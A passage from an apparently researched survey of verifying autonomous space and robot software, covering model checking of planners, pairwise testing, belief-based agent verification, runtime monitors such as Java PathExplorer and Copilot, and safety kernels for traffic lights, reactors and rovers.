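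Pecheur, Penix and Havelund tried this on a small sample model in the language of the Remote Agent's planner. They translated it by hand for the model checkers SPIN, SMV and Murphi. Murphi, a Stanford tool, visits states one at a time, as SPIN does. In his slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur reported that SMV was much easier to use and took about 0.05 seconds, compared with about 30 for the other two. Much of the difference is probably because the planner's models are collections of constraints, which SMV can accept almost unchanged.

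The sample used only part of the planner's language and left out time, a serious omission for a scheduler because a plan can have its activities in the right order and still fail if a turn takes ten minutes too long. NASA researcher Lina Khatib continued the work with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. For a turn that takes between four and five minutes, a clock is set to zero when the turn starts. The spacecraft can finish once the clock reaches four and must finish before it reaches five. UPPAAL can then check properties that depend on durations. But clocks make the search harder, and the translation again covered only part of the planner's language.

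Later researchers worked with larger models. *Automated testing of planning models* (2009) presents a tool that translates a planner's input models so that SPIN can check them. On a model as large as a real mission's, SPIN explored a large part of the possible plans and established "with high probability" that none was unsafe, which is a weaker result than the proof a complete search provides. For the Remote Agent's planner, Smith and colleagues thought a proof might be possible for some requirements, but the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning no program could solve it in every case.

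### Checking each plan instead

Checking a finished plan is much easier than proving something about every plan a model allows. A plan validator tests the finished plan against a list of constraints, without searching.

The Remote Agent team used a plan validator in its tests. Feather and Smith developed it from earlier pilot studies and described it in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*. The validator loaded a plan into a database and evaluated logical statements about it. Most constraints in the domain model had the form "if activity A is in the plan, activity B must also be in the plan, at a certain time relative to A". For example, the camera had to point at an asteroid throughout an exposure. The validator translated these constraints automatically, so it could detect when the planning engine had failed to enforce its own model.

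A check based on the planner's own model could not detect mistakes in that model, because the plan and the check would contain the same mistake. The team therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements. Spacecraft engineers reviewed these in English, and the team expressed them in logic. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the requirements might still be incomplete and that the English might not match the logic.

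Planning researchers later built general validators such as VAL, which checks plans written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A validator needs only the plan and the domain model, so it can check a plan from any source, and researchers now use validators on plans from language models.

### What the planner's tests missed

A validator has nothing to check when the planner returns no plan. Failing to return a plan became the Remote Agent planner's main problem in the last months before the flight.

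The testers described each test by 20 parameters, including the start time of the plan, the condition of the camera and the duration of turns. They picked between two and ten values for each. Trying every combination, including any that could never occur, would have taken about 30 billion tests, so they used 126 tests that together covered every possible pair of values. In another 119 tests, they changed a single value from a scenario known to work, which made failures easier to explain.

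The testers' workload limited the number of tests. A full round of 289 cases took almost six work-weeks, though running the cases took just half a day. The testers spent most of the remaining time updating the cases whenever the software changed and working out why tests had failed.

Smith and colleagues counted the bugs that each approach found:

| Type of bug | Found by changing one value | Found only by testing pairs | Found in other ways |
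|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in the time allowed | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Reasoning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |

Testing pairs of values helped most in detecting when the planner failed to find a plan in time. Smith and his colleagues suggested that these failures often result from several constraints interacting, so a single unusual value is less likely to cause them. Three values could also interact in this way, so testing pairs might miss some of these failures.

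By the end of 1998 the testers had filed 211 problem reports on the planner, most from these tests. In 1999 another 22 problems appeared outside the formal tests, and the team submitted them as change requests to its review board. Nayak and colleagues reported that in the vast majority of these cases the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in time, because its search kept undoing and redoing the same choices. This could easily have happened in flight after a fault, while the spacecraft waited for a new plan.

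They gave several reasons why the tests had missed these cases. The testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The change from a six-day to a two-day scenario had also removed the idle time between activities. The planner could usually use idle time to fit in one more activity without changing the others, but without that time it had to backtrack, which it did badly.

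The third reason was that pairwise testing can miss problems that depend on three values at once. One problem depended on how long the ion engine took to start, how long remained until the next period for photographing asteroids, and how long the turn to the first asteroid took. Suppose, to simplify, that the planner had trouble only when the start-up and the turn together took slightly longer than the time remaining. A start-up of 30 minutes and a turn of 20 minutes would then cause trouble if 45 minutes remained, but not if two hours did. A test suite that covers every pair of values may never combine these three in one test. The quantities were also continuous, so the few values the testers picked might all have been harmless.

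It was too late to rebuild the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on one variable, when the planner might have to make a new plan. They first redesigned the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful combinations. Then they read through the domain model and found 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. For instance, a plan that starts just before a period for photographs may need activities that a plan starting just after the period does not. They wrote 88 tests with start times at, near or between these 25 times.

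The tests revealed two more bugs. They also indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at only about 0.5% of possible start times, or about 14 minutes spread over two days. The team prepared procedures for that case before the flight. The planner produced no faulty plan in flight.

The 88 tests were more informative than a random sample of the same size, because the team knew from reading the model where the planner's behaviour would change and could assume that it stayed similar between those points. The estimate applied to one scenario, and the method was manual, although Nayak and colleagues thought it could be automated. Smith and colleagues wrote that they still had no objective measure of the planner's reliability, because nobody had worked out how to measure how much of a domain model a set of tests covers.

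### Agents with beliefs, goals and intentions

Another group of researchers wrote the agent's decisions in a purpose-built language and checked the resulting program directly. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) uses agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is an entry in a database, such as "altitude is 1,000 feet". A goal is something the agent is supposed to achieve, and an intention is a goal it is currently acting on. These are programming terms and do not imply that the agent has a mind.

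The programmer of a belief-based agent writes rules that connect its beliefs to its actions. For example, a rule for an aircraft might switch it to emergency avoidance when the belief "intruder nearby" appears and the agent believes it is cruising. The agent repeatedly takes in new information, selects a rule that applies and carries out that rule's steps.

Fisher and his colleagues built their model checker on the second version of Java PathFinder. Unlike the first version, which translated Java programs for SPIN, the second runs the program itself in a special environment that can go back and try a different choice. The checker needs no separate model of the agent, which removes the risk that a hand-written model differs from the real code. It does need a substitute for the outside world, so it gives the agent every combination of incoming information that the agent's rules can respond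 to. For example, if a sensor can report a survivor or no survivor, the checker explores both cases.

The properties are in temporal logic, with extra symbols for what the agent believes (B) and intends (I). One of them, in slightly different notation, is:

B(x → <> bad) → not I(x)

The property to be checked is that the agent does not intend to do x if it believes that doing x will eventually lead to something bad. The checker searches for a run that violates this property.

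The property covers only the agent's choice, not whether x is really dangerous. For example, Fisher and colleagues verified that whenever a robot searching a collapsed building believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. If the sensors cannot detect a buried survivor, the robot leaves and the property still holds. Concluding that nobody is left behind requires the further assumption that the sensors detect every survivor, which has to be justified by other means.

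Fisher and his colleagues gave two reasons for accepting this limit. First, no model of the real world is exact, so any proof about the effects of an action depends on an approximation. Second, regulators normally assume that a human pilot will try to fly safely, whereas a model checker can examine whether the agent will try to. They thought it mattered most that an agent never knowingly chooses something dangerous.

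One weakness of the comparison is that an agent that never believes anything is dangerous satisfies the property in every run, because the "if" part is never true. A pilot's training and licence provide some assurance that the pilot will recognise danger, but for the agent that assurance has to come from separate checks on its sensors and on the rules that turn readings into beliefs. Fisher and his colleagues agreed that a complete analysis must include the accuracy of the beliefs, but left that part to others.

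Verifying an agent's choices can still reveal real faults. In a program that controlled a satellite, the checker failed to confirm that the satellite would always eventually get back onto its path. One cause was that the agent would try to move to two places at once if a request to move elsewhere arrived while it was recovering from a broken fuel line.

The approach depends on a design in which one small symbolic program makes the important decisions and continuous control systems, which may include neural networks, carry them out. Fisher and his colleagues considered the reasons for a neural network's actions too opaque for this kind of analysis, and proposed mathematical analysis and simulation for the control systems instead.

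### Twenty-three properties for an unmanned aircraft

The most detailed application was a simulated unmanned aircraft. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, took requirements from Britain's Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does. They turned these into 23 properties, including the following:

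| Requirement | Property |
|---|---|
| Aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right | If the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the emergency-avoidance phase |
| An aircraft must not taxi without permission | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |
| The commander must pay attention to the fuel level | The agent keeps asking the fuel system for information |
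| The commander must change a route that crosses closed airspace | If the agent believes it has received a notice of closure, it eventually believes it has started a diversion |

The property in the first row does not mention turning right. Webster and his colleagues assumed that the sensors are accurate and that, once the agent enters the avoidance phase, the route planner will calculate a right turn and the flight controls will carry it out. The number 23 somewhat overstates the variety, since three of the requirements became the same formula and seven others state only that the agent keeps consulting each of its subsystems.

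The agent initially failed one property, which required it to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level so that an old reading could not remain beside a new one. The agent received a reading at three points in the flight but deleted it at only two. It could therefore hold two conflicting beliefs about its fuel level and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. Simulated flights had never revealed the error because the testers had always given the aircraft plenty of fuel. The method can therefore detect false beliefs caused by how the agent manages its beliefs, but not those caused by a bad sensor.

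After the correction, the check took almost two hours and covered 365 states. SPIN had searched up to 200,000 states of the Remote Agent's executive in 20 seconds. The new checker was much slower because it ran the real program, executing about 1.7 billion instructions.

To check the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues modelled positions, speeds and headings as well as beliefs. In this simple physical model, the belief "separation unsafe" appeared exactly when the distance fell below 500 feet. The checker confirmed that the distance never fell that low at any sensor range tested, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

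They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The aircraft changed direction instantly in the model but turned gradually in the simulator. With a realistic rate of turn, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the property still held when they checked it again. The model still overestimated the closest approach by 109 feet, an error on the unsafe side but too small to matter here.

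The physical model also covered fewer situations. When the agent receives only an "intruder" or "no intruder" signal, the checker can try both at every step, whatever the other aircraft is doing. The check of the 500-foot rule covered only one intruder, flying straight at the aircraft at a constant height.

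## Runtime verification: monitors generated from formulas

To check the 500-foot rule with a model checker, Webster and his colleagues had to decide in advance how the other aircraft would fly. A monitor aboard a real aircraft would compare the measured distance with 500 feet throughout the flight, whatever the other pilot did. Runtime verification therefore needs no model of the aircraft, its surroundings or the program flying it, but it can check only flights that take place.

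During the Remote Agent's tests, engineers at JPL wrote such checks by hand as database queries. A few years later, researchers at NASA Ames began generating monitors automatically from temporal logic formulas.

### From a formula to a program

Suppose a spacecraft may thrust only if its propellant valve has been opened and not closed since. Temporal logic has an operator for this, S, which is read as "since" and looks back in time:

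thrust → ((not closed) S opened)

The part after the arrow is true if the valve was opened at some step and has not been closed at any step after that. It might seem that a monitor has to search the whole history whenever the engine fires. But as Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, explained, the value of a "since" formula depends only on the current event and on the formula's own value one step earlier. If s(t) is the value at step t, then:

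s(t) = opened(t) or (not closed(t) and s(t−1))

The monitor therefore has to remember only one bit, which starts at 0. Here it is on a run of five events:

| Step | Event | Bit before | Bit after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened | 0 | 1 | Nothing to check |
| 2 | Idle | 1 | 1 | Nothing to check |
| 3 | Thrust | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| 4 | Closed | 1 | 0 | Nothing to check |
| 5 | Thrust | 0 | 0 | Violation |

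At step five the valve is not being opened and the stored bit is 0, so s is 0 while the engine is thrusting, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The generator splits a longer formula into its parts and writes one line of code for each, starting with the smallest. Havelund and Roşu's example had nine parts and needed three bits, one for each temporal operator. The work per event depends on the length of the formula, not on how long the program has been running.

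A monitor may also start after the program does. If the valve is already open at that point, the bit is wrongly 0 and the first thrust causes a false alarm. Havelund and Roşu included a weaker "since" that is also true if the valve has not been closed since monitoring began. The bit then starts at 1, which avoids the false alarm but misses a thrust if the valve was already closed when monitoring began and stayed closed.

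A liveness property, such as "an open valve eventually closes", is harder to monitor. Havelund and Roşu warned in an early paper on their tool that any verdict on such a property is provisional, because the recording has to stop at some point. The verdict at step five above is final because it depends only on the first five events.

The monitor reads only the events, so it would work the same way if a neural network had sent the thrust command. But it cannot detect an error that does not occur while it is running. Havelund and Roşu accepted this limitation because they believed engineers were "willing to trade coverage for scalability".

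### Java PathExplorer

In *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer*, Havelund and Roşu (2002) describe the tool they built. It adds instructions to a compiled Java program so that the program reports events as it runs, such as a thread changing a variable or taking a lock. A separate observer, which can be on another computer, receives the events and runs the monitors. The user chooses and names the conditions on the program's variables that the observer can monitor, and the formulas can use only those names.

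Reporting events takes time, and the early version sometimes slowed a program by an order of magnitude. Havelund and Roşu suspected that much of the delay came from communication between the observer and a separate logic engine that evaluated the formulas. A generated monitor does not need that engine. It can also be built into the program, which can then react immediately to a violation but must wait for every check.

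*An In-depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (2024) measured this overhead in 1,571 open-source projects with 160 specifications, and reports that many developers still see it as an obstacle to using monitors. Earlier researchers had found hundreds of new bugs in such projects by monitoring tests that passed. A test usually checks only the result, so a program can break a rule along the way and still pass.

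Havelund and Roşu also used their tool on the controller of K9, an experimental Mars rover at Ames. The controller was about 35,000 lines of C++, so they had to replace the part of the tool that adds instructions to Java programs, but they kept the analysis. The tool found a deadlock with very little effort and without any formula, by looking for errors in runs other than the one observed.

### Predicting errors in other runs

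A data race occurs when two threads can use the same variable at the same time, with no lock to prevent it, and at least one of them changes the variable. In *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs*, Havelund showed how an existing algorithm, Eraser, can detect a possible race even in a run where no race occurred.

His example has two numbers, which can be called A and B. One task adds B to A, and the other adds A to B. Each task locks the number it is changing but reads the other number without locking it. Suppose that in the observed run the first task finishes before the second starts, so they never collide. For each number, Eraser records which locks every task has held when using it:

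1. The first task changes A while holding A's lock. The set of locks protecting A is {A's lock}.
2. The second task reads A while holding only B's lock. No lock is common to both uses, so the set is now empty.
3. Since no lock protects A, Eraser warns that in another run the second task could read A while the first is changing it.

A programmer might remove the race by making each task also lock the number it reads, but then the first task locks A and then B, while the second locks B and then A. If each task takes its first lock before the other takes its second, both wait forever. Havelund's own algorithm, GoodLock, records the order in which each thread takes its locks and warns if two threads take the same pair in opposite orders. It gives no warning if both threads must first take a third lock, because then only one thread at a time can reach the pair.

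Both algorithms can miss errors and can warn of errors that could never happen. The simplest form of Eraser gave too many warnings about variables that one thread sets up without a lock and other threads only read afterwards, so its designers made it ignore this harmless pattern. Havelund found that the choice of run often seemed to make little difference to what Eraser caught. However, Eraser still can't detect errors in code that the run never reaches.

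Later tools continued this work. For example, Daian, Guth and colleagues (2016) presented RV-Predict, which detects data races in Java and C programs.

### A controlled comparison on the K9 rover

Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues also experimented on the K9 controller, in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*. Like the Remote Agent's executive, the controller carried out plans using several threads. The researchers translated its core into about 7,300 lines of Java and put back 12 errors that the developers had already corrected. They used one as a training example, and another turned out to be in code that could never run. The remaining ten were four deadlocks, one data race and five errors in how the controller carried out plans.

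Four groups of two people each had three days of training and then 16 hours on each of three versions of the program:

- **Testing.** Two experienced Ames engineers ran plans that they thought might cause trouble. They also tried different operating systems and changed the priorities of threads.
- **Runtime analysis.** This group used Java PathExplorer to look for deadlocks and races, and DBRover, a monitor for formulas with time limits.
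- **Model checking.** This group used the second version of Java PathFinder.
- **Static analysis.** This group used PolySpace, a commercial tool that examines a program without running it and marks operations that might fail, such as a division by zero.

PolySpace could not read Java, so the static analysis group worked on a C version and looked for different types of errors. Brat and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison. They described the other groups' results on these faults:

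| Seeded fault | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in every version | Found only in the last version |
| Five plan errors | Found the fewest, missing at least two | Found the most | Found more than testing |

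The testing group therefore missed at least five of the ten faults, while the model checking group found almost all of them. The runtime group missed the most complex deadlock because Java PathExplorer could detect only deadlocks involving locks, and the threads in this one were waiting for signals. The deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent in flight also involved signals, so the tool would probably not have predicted it.

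Java PathExplorer gave no false warnings in the experiment, and the group using it could run it on each new version with almost no preparation. Model checking took more work. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had supplied an abstraction in which any operation on time could give any result. The model checking group soon found an apparent error, but spent hours working out that the run leading to it was impossible. They then switched to a more realistic treatment of time, which could hide some real errors but produced fewer false ones.

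The runtime group's success with plan errors is weak evidence for monitors generated from formulas, because the group found many of these errors by reading the program's printed output. For a plan with two drives, one formula they could have monitored was:

[] (first drive ends → <>[0,10] second drive starts)

The formula means that whenever the first drive ends, the second must start within 10 seconds. The group had to write such formulas for each plan and add code to report the events, which they called a "consistent overhead". For short plans, reading the output was quicker, although DBRover sometimes caught an error they had missed.

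If anything, the choice of faults favoured the testers because, as Brat and colleagues pointed out, errors the developers had already found were likely to be the easiest to detect by ordinary means. But with two people in each group, individual skill could account for much of the difference. One member of the runtime group came to know the code almost as well as its developer and found errors just by reading it, and a member of the model checking group had helped to develop the tool.

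The groups also reported 18 previously unknown errors, three of them deadlocks. The testing and runtime groups found many of these, and the model checking group found only two. Brat and colleagues left them out because they could not tell whether some were the same error showing up in different ways. Including them would have made testing look better compared with model checking.

The static analysis group used PolySpace, which took about eight hours for a long run and once took 23. It marked so many operations as possibly unsafe that the group overlooked some obvious errors among them. While sorting through the warnings, however, they read the code closely enough to find four errors of a kind that the tool does not usually catch.

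After the experiment, the researchers generated formulas with a program to avoid the work of writing them by hand. *Experiments with Test Case Generation and Runtime Analysis*, by Artho, Drusinsky and colleagues, describes a program that produces the formulas for each test input. For the rover, a model checker generated every plan structure up to a certain size, and a monitor checked whether the controller carried out each plan correctly. This covers many more plans than people could write by hand, but each run still shows only one ordering of the threads.

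### Copilot

Java PathExplorer was mainly a tool for testing. A monitor used in flight also has to run on a small onboard computer without delaying the flight software. Copilot is a language for such monitors. NASA, the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace began work on it in 2008, according to slides from SoS-VO (2024), an online network for security research.

A Copilot specification consists of streams, which are sequences of values that change at every step. The valve monitor would be a stream of bits in which each bit depends on the current event and the previous bit. Copilot translates the specification into C code for hard real-time systems, where every computation has to finish by a fixed deadline. It can also produce a design for a programmable chip.

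Copilot often monitors the hardware as well as the program. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Copilot* that the most critical systems commonly run copies of the same software on several processors and compare the outputs, because ordinary hardware is not reliable enough. The team also developed monitors that tolerate Byzantine faults, in which a broken component sends different values to different recipients.

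Galois reports that the team flew Copilot on a NASA unmanned aircraft to detect failures of pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. SoS-VO's *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* reports that Copilot has since gone from research software to an engineering tool that NASA maintains under its software rules, and that Copilot's developers can certify the monitors for safety-critical use.

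Engineers can also avoid writing the formulas themselves. Dutle, Muñoz and colleagues (2020) connected Copilot to FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English with an exact meaning. They used the two tools to generate monitors for ICAROUS, software that lets unmanned aircraft operate autonomously.

An alarm is useful in flight only if something responds to it. *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot* (Perez, Goodloe and Dedden, 2024) includes the response in its definition of runtime verification. When the monitor detects a violation, it starts a procedure that steers the system into a safe state. Someone has to design that procedure separately, and it may start only after the violation has done damage. Components that block a dangerous command before it takes effect avoid this delay.

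### A robot arm for space debris

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) summarises a recent study in which researchers used FRET to monitor a robot that grasps debris in orbit. A service spacecraft with a camera, an arm and a gripper must find a suitable place to grasp a piece of debris, take hold of it and pull it closer without a collision.

The grasping system already existed when the researchers began to verify it. They wrote 20 requirements, including that the arm touches the debris in the right place and applies the right force. They used Dafny, a tool that proves properties of programs without running them, and ROSMonitoring, which generates monitors for robots.

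They ran the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. When they introduced faults, the monitors detected them. The researchers had chosen these faults themselves, so this is better evidence that the monitors worked as designed than that they would catch an unexpected fault. Less expectedly, some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not fit the limits of the testbed's hardware. Such gaps would have been hard to find by proof alone, because a proof about the program depends on assumptions about the camera and the arm.

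### Signals that match the formula

In the valve example, "closed" could mean that the program sent the command to close, that the position sensor reads "closed", or that no propellant is flowing. These usually agree, but if the valve sticks closed and the monitor reads only commands, the command "open" sets the bit to 1 and the monitor allows a thrust with no propellant. Some terms are harder to connect to a signal. One of the debris requirements concerns choosing the optimal grasping point, which no sensor measures, so engineers have to decide how to calculate it.

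The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because a signal did not mean what its name suggested. In the most likely explanation, given in Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, the lander unfolded its legs 1.5 kilometres above the surface, and the jolt set off the sensors meant to detect the landing. The software stored the signal. At 30 metres, it began to check for a landing, found the stored signal and shut off the engine.

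A monitor for the rule "the engine shuts off only after touchdown" would have allowed this if it had read "touchdown" from the same stored signal. The lander had a radar altimeter, which guided the descent down to 30 metres. A monitor that compared the touchdown signal with the altimeter reading could have raised an alarm as soon as the sensors reported a landing at 1.5 kilometres, but only if someone had thought to write a rule that a landing signal at that height must be false.

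## Safety kernels and command checkers

Safety kernels block dangerous commands before they take effect. The idea comes from computer security, where some operating systems contain a security kernel, a small program that controls all access to classified data so that a faulty or hostile program elsewhere in the system cannot leak it. *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989), first presented at a symposium in 1986, examined whether a kernel could guarantee safety in the same way.

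### What a kernel can rule out

Rushby concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but cannot prevent faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should. He explained in a later survey, *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), that a kernel influences the programs above it only by withholding facilities. If programs can reach a valve only through the kernel, and the kernel provides no way to open the valve during refuelling, no program can open it then. But the kernel cannot make a program open the valve when the engine needs propellant.

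A kernel can also enforce an order of events. In Rushby's example, "ready, aim, fire", the kernel can block the firing program until the aiming program has run, but it cannot ensure that the aiming program aimed at the right thing. Rushby considered the objection that a kernel could bring about good behaviour by providing the only way to achieve something. He thought this effect was secondary, because the kernel works by denying the alternatives.

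In 1972, a panel on computer security set out three requirements for such a mechanism. It must enforce its policy correctly, which in practice means it has to be small enough to analyse completely. Every access must go through it, and no other program may be able to alter it. Rushby noted that designers of security kernels could rarely fit every critical function inside the kernel, so they also trusted some programs outside it.

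Safety adds a difficulty, because the harm happens in the physical world and the kernel is a program. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, put it as a condition: the variables in the safety rule must be under the kernel's control. If a rule mentions something the kernel does not control, the kernel alone cannot guarantee it. The other condition is that nothing outside the kernel can make the rule false. Rushby's formal version, in slightly different notation, is:

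for every α in op*: P(α)

P is the safety rule, op is the set of all operations inside or outside the kernel, and op* is the set of all sequences of those operations. The formula requires the rule to hold after every such sequence. Designers of security kernels assume that a malicious opponent wrote the rest of the software, and the formula covers that case. The guarantee would be the same whether a symbolic planner or a neural network chose the operations.

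### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann tried this out on a set of traffic lights. The software in a real controller could exceed ten megabytes of source code, since it had to handle sensors in the road, messages from a network and emergency vehicles. His kernel had seven operations. Two of them show how it worked:

- **Turn a direction green.** The kernel accepts this only if the direction is red, every conflicting direction is also red, and each of those has been red long enough for the junction to clear.
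- **Turn a direction red.** The kernel accepts this only if the direction has been yellow for the required time.

To show that the rules hold after any sequence of operations, Ammann only had to consider the last operation. For example, only two of the seven operations can change a red light to another colour, and both check the clearance time first. His proofs were informal sketches, but they covered a few pages of specification instead of the whole controller.

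He then considered a published controller program with a known fault. At one point it switched the north-south lights directly from green to red and the east-west lights to green. If the program had called the kernel, the kernel would have rejected the first change because the north-south lights had not been yellow, and the second because they were still green. This would have prevented collisions, but eastbound drivers might have had to wait a very long time.

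He deliberately left one timing rule out of the kernel, the minimum time a light stays green. Ending a green light early is not dangerous in itself, and it may be necessary to let an ambulance through. A kernel that enforced the rule would have blocked a legitimate command without improving safety.

Ammann's kernel controlled the commands to the lamps but not the lamps themselves, so a short circuit could light two conflicting green lamps even after a safe series of commands. Real traffic lights already had a separate hardware device that monitored the lamps and switched the lights to a flashing mode if they conflicted. But that device had less information about the junction. It required only 2.6 seconds in total for the yellow and clearance periods, the minimum for any junction. If an engineer had set one direction to four seconds of yellow and two of clearance, the device would have accepted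 a change after five seconds, while the kernel would have refused it. Ammann recommended using both the device and the kernel.

### Policies for a magnet and a reactor

A junction has few rules, and most of them are prohibitions. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika collected the rules for two more complicated systems at the University of Virginia. One was an experimental device for brain surgery that used six superconducting electromagnets around the patient to move a small magnet, the "seed", through the brain to a tumour. The other was a two-megawatt research reactor. They identified 42 safety policies for the surgical device and 43 for the reactor, and expected the reactor's total to rise as the analysis continued.

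A few of the policies, with what each would require of a kernel, are:

| System | Policy | What the kernel has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | The current requested for a coil must be between −100 and +100 amps | Refuse a command |
| Magnet | An X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it is switched on | Refuse a command that comes too early |
| Magnet | If the seed moves faster than 2 millimetres per second, the coil currents must go to zero | Issue a command |
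| Reactor | If power exceeds 125% of the maximum, the control rods must drop into the core to stop the reaction | Issue a command |
| Reactor | The regulating rod must be adjusted at least once a second, according to the power output | Make sure that another program keeps working |

The first two fit Rushby's account exactly. The next two are duties to act. A kernel can perform them if it has its own access to the devices, but this goes beyond withholding facilities. The kernel has to run often enough to notice the danger and receive a correct reading, and the device has to respond. These policies are still manageable, because cutting the current or dropping the rods is one simple command that leads to a safe state. Rushby gave aircraft flight control as the standard example of a system with no safe alternative to normal service. Refusing commands is not enough in such a system, and a backup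 controller has to take over.

The last policy is the hardest for a kernel to enforce. The kernel could check that an adjustment had arrived within the last second, and shut the reactor down if none had. But to check that the adjustment was right for the current power level, it would need to contain much of the control program it was supposed to guard.

Knight and Wika wanted to know whether one kernel could serve many applications. They sorted the policies using fault trees, diagrams that trace a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. They found a pattern common to computer-controlled devices and derived from it twelve classes of policy, such as device failure, operator error and sensor input. The policies of both systems fitted these classes very well and differed mostly in details such as limits, which an engineer could supply as parameters. A general kernel could detect a device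 failure in four ways: the device reports it, does not answer a command, stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, or leaves its surroundings in an unexpected state. But Knight and Wika developed the classes from these same two systems, so the good fit is weak evidence that a third would fit as well.

Knight and Wika planned for their prototype to enforce six of the twelve classes, those near the top of the fault tree and closest to the operation of the devices. Judging by that description, the six were system operation, device operation, device failure, commands from the software to a device, software error and the response to a failure. They left out the others because the benefits were smaller and a larger kernel would have been slower, more expensive and harder to verify. If sensor input was among the classes left out, as seems likely, the kernel would have cut the current based on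 a speed reading whose accuracy depended on another part of the system.

They also distinguished their design from other programs that engineers called safety kernels, many of which offered services that kept a system safe if the application used them properly. In Rushby's design, the application cannot bypass the kernel, which is hard to arrange on an ordinary computer. Wika and Knight (1994), in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, recognised from their work on the surgical device that a kernel would have to coexist with a lot of unreliable software, including the system software. An operating system that can reach a device directly, or overwrite the kernel's memory, breaks the conditions the guarantee depends on.

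Wika evaluated the design in a 1995 dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*. He concluded that a kernel could enforce a significant set of policies, those directly related to the operation of devices, and could do so reliably even if certain components failed. He also showed that a program could generate the kernel's source code from a specification of the policies. This reduces the risk of programming errors, but developers must also trust the generator.

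### Accepting, refusing and interrupting requests on a robot

Timing matters with robots because a command to move may be harmless on its own but dangerous while the robot is drilling. Engineers at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, divided a robot's software into layers. A decision layer made plans and carried them out by sending requests to a functional layer. Each module in the functional layer controlled a device or performed a task such as avoiding obstacles, and sent back a report when it finished.

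The LAAS engineers placed a program called the Requests and Replies Checker, or R2C, between the two layers. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes how R2C used all the requests and reports to keep its own record of the robot's state. If a request would lead to a forbidden state, R2C rejected it or stopped a task that was already running. For example, if the robot was finding its position by satellite, R2C did not let it start driving to a target when reception was below 10%, and stopped it if reception fell below 10% on the way.

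R2C had two weaknesses. It kept its own record of the robot's state, separate from that of the modules, so the two could disagree. It also mainly filtered requests, while the modules exchanged data directly. For example, the navigation module published a speed and the module that drove the wheels read it. A rule that the wheels must not follow an outdated speed concerns data that did not appear in the requests.

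The team therefore moved the checks into the functional layer itself. They already used a tool called GenoM to build the modules. They wrote a program that translated GenoM's module descriptions into BIP, a framework for describing software as components that can act together only in specified ways. An engine then ran the BIP model on the robot, so the model that the engineers analysed was also the controller. Engineers added each safety rule as a connection between components, with a condition attached. On Dala, a rover that the team used for a simulated Mars mission, the rules could have these effects:

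- **Accept or refuse.** The robot may start driving to a target only if earlier requests to set its navigation parameters and its speed have succeeded. Otherwise the module rejects the request and reports why.
- **Refuse because of another task.** If the high-resolution camera is taking a picture, the robot rejects a request to move, because the picture would blur.
- **Interrupt another task.** If a request arrives to communicate with the orbiter while the robot is moving, the robot stops moving and then accepts the request.
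- **Interrupt because of old data.** If the navigation module has not updated its speed for more than ten ticks of the clock, the robot stops.

Choosing whether to refuse a new request or interrupt the running task means deciding which has priority. Bensalem and colleagues stated that the rules would keep the functional layer out of unsafe states even if the programs in the decision layer contained errors, which is Rushby's second condition. The guarantee covered when each piece of the modules' code could run but not what it computed, so an error in calculating a speed could still send the robot the wrong way.

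Adding rules could also stop the robot from working. In one case, the team forbade the navigation module to read a map of obstacles that was too old. D-Finder, a tool that searches BIP models for deadlocks, found that this rule could freeze the software:

1. The map reaches its age limit, so the navigation module may not read it and waits for a new one.
2. While it waits, its timer cannot advance.
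3. The team had synchronised the timers of all the modules, so the other timers stop too.
4. The mapping module needs its timer to run before it can produce a new map, so the new map never comes.

The rule stopped the robot from acting on an outdated map, as the team intended, but it also stopped the robot from acting at all. Rushby's distinction explains why a kernel does not prevent omissions, and this case shows that a kernel can also cause them. A designer who adds prohibitions therefore has to check separately that the system can still make progress. D-Finder let the team do that for a substantial part of the functional layer, but not all of it.

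### Testing the checkers with badly timed requests

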